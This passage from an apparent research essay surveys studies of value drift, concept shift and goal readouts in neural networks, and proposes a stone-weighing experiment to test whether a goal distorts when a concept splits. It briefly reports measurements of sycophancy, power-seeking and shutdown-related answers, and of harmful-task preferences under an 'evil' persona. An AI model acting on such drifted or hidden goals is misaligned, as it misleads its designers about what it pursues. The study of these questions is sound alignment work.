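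Changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. The correlations for sycophancy and power-seeking were negative. The researchers suggest that these directions may encode the absence of the behaviour, or that the scores may run the opposite way. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the measure, because the distance between two averages stays the same regardless of which is labelled positive.

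The distances and the behaviour might also both depend on how much training altered the network. The supervised runs used learning rates two to four times higher than the reinforcement learning runs did, and took more than twice as many steps. Each combination of model, method and task had only one run, and nobody restored a distance to see whether the old behaviour came back.

Still, the internal measurements revealed changes that behavioural scores alone would not have. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy in one model, got worse early in training and later partly recovered, while the internal representations kept moving further from their starting point. So a model that behaves as it used to may not have returned to its old internal state.

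In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured only behaviour. They asked models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they used Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but the probability of a supporting one rose by 0.15.

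Later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers usually changed these stances less, perhaps because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express similar values.

A shift in stance could mean that the model pursues something different, or that its concept of immigration has changed. The answers in WildChat came from a chatbot that tended to give neutral replies and refusals, so the Llama model may also only have picked up that chatbot's manner. The study tracks what models express, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

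### Which values spread to which

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) linked concepts and behaviour more closely in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. They trained separate copies of four models, each copy on one value, and tested how this affected the other values. The tests were short scenarios in which following one value would lead to a different action than following another.

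If a model acts on a value in a fraction *a* of the scenarios before training and *a′* afterwards, the spread to that value is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise

A rise from 60 to 80 percent therefore gives 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap. A fall from 60 to 45 percent gives −0.25.

Before this training, the researchers extracted a contrastive direction for each value from responses that supported or opposed it. They predicted that training on one value would most affect values with similar directions. Predictions from the best methods using the network's activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured results, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on written descriptions of the values. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so the predictions are useful but far from reliable.

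The result suggests that a network's existing representations affect how a newly trained value generalizes beyond its training cases. If engineers trained a network to prefer ordinary diamonds, its preference for carbon-14 diamonds might depend on how similarly it had represented the two before that training. Brown and Young's maze agents generalized their goals in a comparable way, according to which features were easiest to learn.

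The study measures how training changes which values the models act on, at least in written scenarios. But it uses each value's direction before training as a predictor and doesn't track how that direction changes during training, so it can't show whether training gave a network a new preference about the same concept or changed how the network represents the concept.

### Words rearranged on a grid

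A language model's activations also change as it reads, while its parameters stay fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters a list of the words visited on a long walk across the grid, and the model had to predict a neighbouring word at each step.

After enough steps, the model's activations for the words, reduced to two dimensions, formed a recognisable picture of the grid. The researchers measured this with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

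E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here A_ij is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. If three words stand in a row and their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2, counting each pair once. If the middle word lies at 2 and the last at 1, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. In the experiment, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved rapidly.

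This is a clear change of position relative to other words, but the old meanings were still there. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer and on opposite sides in a later one. When the researchers rearranged the days of the week, the ordinary weekly circle still dominated the activations, and the new order appeared in weaker dimensions. The model still predicted well in the new order. It seems to have added a temporary ontology while keeping the permanent one.

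The model may also make little use of the new arrangement. Park and colleagues report a preliminary test in which editing the main dimensions affected the predictions. Yet *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often can't use such structures flexibly, for example when instructions come between the walk and the prediction. A model could also do much of the task by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) favours an explanation that combines this copying with a representation of the grid.

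### Facts that flip during a conversation

After the opposite-day experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a better probe by adding reversed questions to its training data, so it had to find a direction that worked in both situations. They then had Gemma process conversations that another model had produced. In one, the user leads the model to talk about its own consciousness.

The probe's score is the sum of the margins for each question, where a margin is the value for the factual answer minus the value for the non-factual answer. If a question's values are 3 and −2 at the start of the conversation, its margin is 5. If they later become −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the non-factual answer now has the higher value. Margins reversed in this way for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but stayed roughly the same for general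 science questions.

The researchers think Gemma was playing roles and that its knowledge probably hadn't changed, although the coverage of "factual" seemed to change. When Gemma processed an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the margin flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories presented openly as fiction had a much smaller effect.

In that case, the direction might always have represented "what the current speaker holds to be true" rather than "true". The two are ordinarily the same, even on opposite day, when the speaker knows the right answers and says the reverse. They differ when the speaker is a character with strange beliefs. This would be a case of Armstrong's model splintering, but the concept that splintered would be the researchers' label for the direction, and the network's ontology would not have to change.

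The researchers also added a direction to the model's activations before it answered. The same edit could have opposite effects on the answers at different points in a conversation. A concept's effect may therefore depend on context.

### A collector and a vandal

Two networks could control robots in a jewellery shop, one that collects diamonds and one that smashes them. Both networks need to tell diamonds from glass and predict where the diamonds will be. A probe could work equally well on both networks, and a sparse autoencoder could find the same diamond feature in each. Removing the feature would spoil both robots' plans.

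In terms of expected utility, both networks use the concept of a diamond to compute P, the probability of each outcome, and differ only in U, the utility of each outcome. Position and coverage describe the concept, regardless of the network's goal. Only the effect can reveal the goal, and only if the measured output is a choice between outcomes. If researchers made a pebble activate the diamond feature, the collector should pick up the pebble and the vandal should try to smash it.

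None of these studies runs such a test while a concept is changing. The pretraining studies measure influence on the next word, but a network can use a preposition detector to choose a verb without having a goal about prepositions. Elcock and colleagues measure answers to questions about power and shutdown, but don't edit the directions they track.

Liu and colleagues come closest, because they observe choices and select directions partly by how strongly they steer the model. But a direction calculated from honest and dishonest responses may combine the concept of honesty with a disposition to be honest. De Blanc's problem requires the concept and its utility to be separate, because the question is what happens to the utility when the concept changes.

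Some language models may have no goals beyond dispositions of this kind. For those models, there is nothing further to observe, and de Blanc's problem doesn't arise.

### How the restatement does on the four tests

Internal concept shift covers more cases than the restatements in terms of labels and behaviour, neither of which covers the diamond maker that reorganises its memory. It can also describe the corridor, if a network's single representation of the second cell splits into "one step from the left" and "two steps from the right". But it doesn't cover the sister who doesn't exist, because a concept can lose its referent and remain active in the network. For example, a language model can discuss phlogiston, so it presumably has some representation of it, even though it has also learned that there is no such substance.

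The restatement correctly leaves out CoinRun, where the coin moved and the network didn't change. But it includes Pythia learning about prepositions and Gemma adopting a role, neither of which is a crisis. To pass the separation test, it must also require that the new model of the world is better and that a goal depends on the concept that changed. Researchers can often check the first condition by comparing predictions. They can state the second, but they can't yet check it in a network with these methods.

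A perfect concept tracker would do part of the rebinding. If it followed "carbon" from a model based on atoms to one based on nuclei, the designers would know where to attach the old goal for ordinary carbon. Concept tracking is the closest thing in this literature to a practical tool for rebinding.

A method that prevented concepts from changing would be less helpful. Elcock and colleagues tried a mild version by adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. In the two models they tested, the strongest penalty reduced the average change in behaviour from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points, but it also suppressed beneficial changes. A strict enough penalty on a diamond maker would produce something like AIXI-atomic, which keeps its old concepts whatever it observes.

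The restatement passes the open-choice test if researchers report every successor of a concept that has split, but fails if they look only for the closest match. Suppose the old concept was active for all 1,000 diamonds in a test set, five of which were made of carbon-14. The new network has one feature that is active for all diamonds and another that is active only for carbon-12 diamonds. The first matches the old concept on 1,000 diamonds and the second on 995, so a program that picks the closest match will choose the first. It would do so even if the designers wanted only carbon-12 diamonds, because the old network could not distinguish the two kinds and responded to both.

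## A formulation for trained networks and an experiment to test it

With a perfect concept tracker, designers could learn that "carbon" had become two features, but not what the network would then do about either of them. That question makes sense only if the network has a model of the world that can change and a goal that depends on that model. Nobody writes the model or the goal into a trained network, so we first need evidence that training can produce them.

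### Do trained agents have models of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of tasks must have learned how its environment works. The agent in the proof receives a goal along with its observations. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. For goals of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

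The proof doesn't require anyone to look inside the agent. Instead, an experimenter offers it either-or goals and notes which half it pursues. Suppose a robot will push a door 100 times and can succeed in one of two ways: the door opens more than *k* times, or it opens at most *k* times. If the robot pursues "more than *k*" when *k* is 69 or less and "at most *k*" from 70 upwards, it behaves as though the door opens about 70 percent of the time. Enough questions of this kind give an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

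|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. But if P is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent can therefore be very capable and know almost nothing about rare events. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results may not need a model at all.

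The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't, as does Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. In Goyal and Yadav's version, the agent must have a model that predicts its observations.

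None of this identifies the agent's ontology. The experimenter asks about states they have already named, so two agents with different categories could give the same answers. Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover how the environment actually behaves, not the agent's own picture of it, and they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

Studies of agents' internals show that, at least in small games, some trained agents have models and act on them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the box-pushing game Sokoban from rewards alone. The network stores its future moves in particular channels, and the connections between those channels encode how each move changes a position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes editing a Sokoban agent's plans to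 make it follow a different route. In one layer, the edits worked 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for edits based on random probes.

### Where researchers have found goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside a maze agent. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to find cheese, but it sometimes goes to the upper right corner instead. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and 11 of them mark the location of the cheese.

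The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 percent of 200 cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

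An agent that avoided cheese would also need these channels, just as the vandal in the jewellery shop needed the concept of a diamond. The evidence that cheese is a goal is that the rest of the network steers the agent towards the place the channels mark, though not always. Three distances in the maze predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The network seems to have more than one goal and to switch between them depending on its surroundings.

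Language models offer a more direct candidate. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a utility for each task from the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the models' activations. For Gemma 3, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities of tasks not used to train it. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the activations on the words describing one task and subtracted it from those on the words describing the other. As they varied the strength of this edit, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 to about 0.99.

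That is close to a goal readout, but its values depend on the role the model is playing. In Gemma's activations, harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones when the model acted as an ordinary assistant, and higher when the prompt told it to be evil. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a related direction. Activation along this direction rose for certain words after training taught a model to prefer them. Steering along it also changed how confident the model sounded and how often it backtracked, so the direction may measure how well an answer is going rather than the model's goal.

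A value that researchers find in a network can also have little influence on the network's choices. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo (2026) could tell from a language model's activations which action was better even when the model chose a worse one, but pushing the activations along the direction that distinguished better actions had weak and inconsistent effects. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an open OpenAI model a grid with a key and a locked door, and fitted a linear value function to its activations and moves. After the model had reasoned about its next move, the function predicted 45.2 percent of moves in new states, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study,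 tested the same model with a key that had no use, and the model still collected it in 17 percent of runs.

Researchers should accept a goal readout only if editing it changes what the agent chooses. The maze agent and Gemma partly meet that standard.

### Is "ontology" the wrong word?

Some alignment researchers doubt that the word suits neural networks. It suggests that a mind works in two phases, first describing its input in terms of objects and then reasoning about those objects. If O is the description and R the reasoning, the whole system is

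F(x) = R(O(x))

A network may have no point where description ends and reasoning begins, because each layer may just filter and combine what it receives. Or it may have too many such points, since we could cut the network after any layer and call everything before the cut its ontology.

A trained network's concepts may also be poorly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary training. The evolved network was well organised inside, whereas the trained one had a disorganised structure that the researchers call a "fractured entangled representation". If large models are similar, what we call one concept could be a set of unrelated fragments, and further training might improve some and leave the rest unchanged. The essay *Will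 AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds that an agent may have several ontologies at once, as people do.

These are good reasons not to think of a network's ontology as a single list. Stating the problem requires only a place in the network from which the goal is computed and a way to tell which outcomes look the same there. The choice of place matters a great deal because in the first layer, any two pictures that differ in one pixel look different, so no concept could split there. The most sensible choice is the layer that feeds the part of the network that selects actions. If a network has no such layer, or if neighbouring layers give conflicting results, the formulation below doesn't apply to it.

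### The problem in terms of r and g

Let *x* be an outcome that the agent could bring about, such as a tray of diamonds. The network represents *x* as a list of activations, r(x). A goal readout, *g*, turns the list into a value, and the agent tends to choose outcomes with higher values:

V(x) = g(r(x))

The agent learned its goal from a limited set of outcomes, T. Engineers then train the network further to predict what it will observe, which changes its representation from *r* to *r′* and improves its predictions. This further training includes no rewards, labels or instructions, so it adds no new information about the goal. What should the new readout, *g′*, be, and what will it be if nobody intervenes?

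A readout that respects the old training has to satisfy

g′(r′(x)) = g(r(x)) for every *x* in T

If all the reasonable readouts that satisfy this condition rank the agent's options in the same way, the agent needs only a translation. If *r′* no longer distinguishes two outcomes in T that *g* valued differently, no readout satisfies the condition, and the goal has lost a concept. The hardest case is when several readouts satisfy it but disagree about an outcome outside T. Improving the agent's predictions won't determine which one to use, so if the designers care about that outcome, someone has to choose a readout.

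De Blanc suggested something similar at the end of his paper. One could specify a single model, give utilities for only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the others, instead of translating between two models. The set T corresponds to the states whose utilities are given.

The update has to change the network's categories and not only its beliefs, because only a change in categories causes problems for *g*. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls this an ontological shift, and its example is an agent that stops believing in dogs altogether. It calls the change an ontic shift when an agent comes to believe that a particular dog exists.

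This formulation meets the four tests better than the earlier ones. It covers the missing sister, because *r′* has no outcome in which anyone finds her, and readouts that fit all the old training could still differ on whether to keep looking. It leaves out AIXI, whose goal doesn't read from a model, as well as AIXI-atomic and CoinRun, where *r* never changes. A solution would have to supply *g′*, which the diamond maker lacks. Since the condition applies only to T, it doesn't settle the carbon-14 question in advance.

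### Six hundred of one or a thousand of the other

Suppose the old network had a feature *c* and the agent's goal was to have as much *c* as possible. The new network distinguishes two kinds, *a* and *b*, so that c = a + b. Every example in the goal training happened to be *a*. If a unit of *a* is worth 1 and a unit of *b* is worth *w*, then

V = a + w·b

Because *b* was always zero, V equaled *c* in training for every value of *w*. Now the agent can have either 600 units of *a* or 1,000 units of *b*. It takes *b* if *w* is above 0.6, because 1,000*w* is then more than 600.

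The old agent would have taken the thousand, but it couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Its choice therefore wasn't a judgment about *b* and doesn't show that *w* must be 1.

Retraining on the old examples doesn't help. If training reduces the squared error between V and the correct value *y*, it adjusts *w* in proportion to

∂(V − y)²/∂w = 2(V − y)·b

This is zero whenever *b* is zero, so *w* keeps its initial value. Three ordinary ways of setting up the new readout give *w* three different values.

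| How the new readout gets its weights | *w* | Value of 1,000 *b* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It goes on reading the total, *c* | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 *b* |
| It learns weights for *a* and *b*, starting from zero | 0 | 0 | 600 *a* |
| It learns weights for *a*, *b* and *c*, starting from zero | 0.5 | 500 | 600 *a* |

In the last row, *a* and *c* are always active together in training, so each gets half the credit, and *b* inherits *c*'s half. This assumes the network learns *a* and *c* at the same speed. If *c* were twice as salient, the formula Brown and Young used for their maze agents would give *w* = 0.8, and the agent would take the *b*.

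An agent whose readout never changes can be just as arbitrary. Suppose *g* measures how far the activations extend in one direction, and that after the update *a* still points exactly that way while *b* has the same length but points in a different direction. Then *w* is the cosine of the angle between them. At 50 degrees, *w* is 0.64 and the agent takes the *b*. At 57 degrees, *w* is 0.54 and the agent takes the *a*. Training produced the angle because it helped with prediction, not because of its effect on the goal.

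### The same choice in the earlier framings

Someone watching for statistical concept shift would notice nothing here, because the world has produced the same things with the same labels as before.

With model splintering, the problem appears once someone lists two candidates, *w* = 1 and *w* = 0, because the second option is then worth either 1,000 or nothing. If the agent averages the two, it values that option at 500 and takes the 600 *a* instead. That is the right choice if the designers wanted *w* to be below 0.6, but no one has checked this with them.

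A researcher looking for goal misgeneralization can see which option the agent takes but can't judge the choice without already knowing what *w* should be. Taking *a* wastes 400 units if *w* should be 1, and taking *b* wastes 600 if *w* should be 0.

The theorem on natural latents can guarantee that the new model still contains *c*. Carrying the old goal over in terms of *c* makes *w* equal to 1, so the agent takes the thousand. If observations separated *a* from *b*, designers would have two latent variables but no value for *w*.

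A researcher tracking internal concepts, perhaps with a crosscoder, would see *c* split into *a* and *b*, possibly in time to warn the designers. But *w* is a property of the readout, not the features, so to find it the researcher has to examine how the agent's choices depend on *b*, or offer the agent some *b* and see how it responds.

### Experiments that come close

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) studied agents with a world model, a reward head that predicts rewards from it, and an actor that chooses actions. After the agents had learned one task, Nijjer fixed the actor's parameters while the world model kept learning from a second task. A competent agent scored about 0.96 on the first task, but in three runs with the fixed actor, the scores fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. The actor still applied the same rule to the same activations, but their meaning had changed.

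These agents didn't revisit their old experience, so the world model may also have lost what it had learned about the first task. In longer experiments where the agents kept replaying old experience, the reward head recognised rewarded moments from old tasks about as well as before, but the actor still lost one of its skills. One part of an agent can therefore keep up with a changing representation while another doesn't, so an experimenter has to say in advance which part counts as *g*.

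Drift can also affect a readout in language models. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a system in which part of the reward depends on a network's representation of the text. When the researchers kept that network fixed, the output had a variance of 0.002 over 1,000 training steps, compared with 0.087 when they used the network that was still in training.

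In both studies the representation changed, but neither shows a concept splitting. Brown and Young tested preferences between objects where training had left the choice open, but their second stage of training rewarded a new goal. The order of the stages also mattered. When both stages rewarded a cross, for instance, the agent learned to value the colour of the second cross less than it otherwise would have, and reversing the stages could change its final preferences.

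### A proposed experiment

A cleaner test would change only the concepts. It could use a simulated room with grey stones, half light and half heavy. Heavy stones have a faint speckle but otherwise look and move like light ones. A scale in the corner displays the weight of any stone that passes over it. The room, the stones and the ratio of light to heavy never change.

The experiment has four stages.

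1. A network watches recordings of the room and learns to predict where the stones will move. It doesn't have to predict the scale's display. A narrow layer in the middle limits what it can store, so it has little reason to keep the speckle.

2. An action-selecting part, added after the narrow layer, learns from rewards to deliver as many stones as possible. It practises only with light stones, and often has to choose between a small pile and a large one. The representation stays fixed.

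3. The rewards stop. The network goes back to the same recordings, but now has to predict the display as well. To do that it must learn to use the speckle, and its single concept of a stone should split in two.

4. The agent chooses between six light stones and various numbers of heavy ones. If it is indifferent between six light stones and eight heavy ones, *w* is 6/8, or 0.75.

Before the third stage, researchers need to check that a probe on the narrow layer can't distinguish heavy stones from light ones, and that the agent prefers ten heavy stones to six light ones. Otherwise the network already has both concepts, and there is no single concept to split. After the third stage, the agent should still prefer ten light stones to six light stones, which shows that it hasn't forgotten its task.

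The third stage should have three versions. In the first, the action-selecting part stays fixed. In the second, it keeps training on stored examples of light stones while the representation changes. In the last, a new action-selecting part is trained on those examples after the representation has finished changing. All three use the same information about the goal, so any consistent difference in *w* must come from the method.

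| Control | Change to the experiment | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Equally long third stage, without the display | Does any further training disturb the goal? |
| Settled goal | Rewards for both kinds of stone | Does *w* stay at 1 when the goal training fixes it? |
| Reverse order | Display first, then rewards | Does it matter that the distinction came after the goal? |
| Swap | Rewards for heavy stones only | Does the speckle itself attract or repel the agent? |

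Three runs per version would be too few. With 30 networks, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points if half of them take the ten heavy stones.

### Which results would count

The clearest sign of a crisis would be agents that still handle light stones well and predict the scale correctly, but end up with different values of *w* depending on the method or the random starting point. The goal training was the same for all of them, so it could not explain the difference. The drift control would have to stay close to 1. Editing the new feature for heavy stones should also change the agent's choices, which would show that the choices depend on the split concept.

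If *w* stayed close to 1 in every network and every version, that would be evidence against a crisis. Networks would retain the old concept alongside the new ones and keep using it, at least in cases this simple. Designers who wanted only light stones would still be unhappy, but they could predict what the agent would do.

The reverse-order control could also count against the idea. If agents that knew about weight all along showed the same spread in *w*, the ambiguous goal training would explain the spread by itself, and the change of concepts would add nothing to ordinary goal misgeneralization.

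A value of about 0.5 in every network would be harder to classify. It would mean that training extends goals by a consistent rule, as de Blanc's φ does, but one that nobody chose. An agent that failed with all stones would only have forgotten its task. If it failed only when heavy stones were present, the goal would have broken down visibly, which Armstrong ranked as less dangerous than hidden distortion.

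A positive result would show that a crisis can happen in a network built to have one, but not how often crises happen in large models. To find that out, researchers would need to identify concepts that split during ordinary training and test the model's choices just before and just after each split.

### If the goal and the model are inseparable

Most agents may not have a strict division between *r* and *g*. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent that plays the survival game Crafter. The paper records how the agent's estimate of future reward responds when a single thing in a scene is changed. After long training, the responses reflected how the game works, so the part of the agent that estimates value had also become a model of the world.

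The objection also has a mathematical version. *g* can undo any rotation of the activations in *r*, so we can't determine from behaviour alone where the representation ends and the goal begins.

The experiment doesn't depend on where *r* ends and *g* begins. The weight *w* is the ratio of two values of V, and we can infer it from the agent's choices, however the network is structured. If *r* and *g* share parameters, any update that improves the predictions may also change the goal, so a crisis seems more likely than in a network that keeps them separate.

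Entanglement makes a change in *w* harder to explain. If *w* drops from 1 to 0.4, the network may value heavy stones less, or it may no longer represent them properly as stones. One way to tell is to give the agent a task in which heavy stones are only a means, such as holding down a lever to reach a pile of light ones. If it uses them competently, its concept of them is probably intact and the change is in the goal.

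The objection is strongest for systems whose choices don't fit any stable V. Brown and Young's maze agents had coherent preferences even between unfamiliar objects, so they would be good subjects for this experiment. The value function that Okcu and colleagues fitted to their language model predicted fewer than half of its moves. The method may be at fault, or the model may have no single goal in the grid. A better representation could still change how such a system behaves, but the system would have no goal to carry over.
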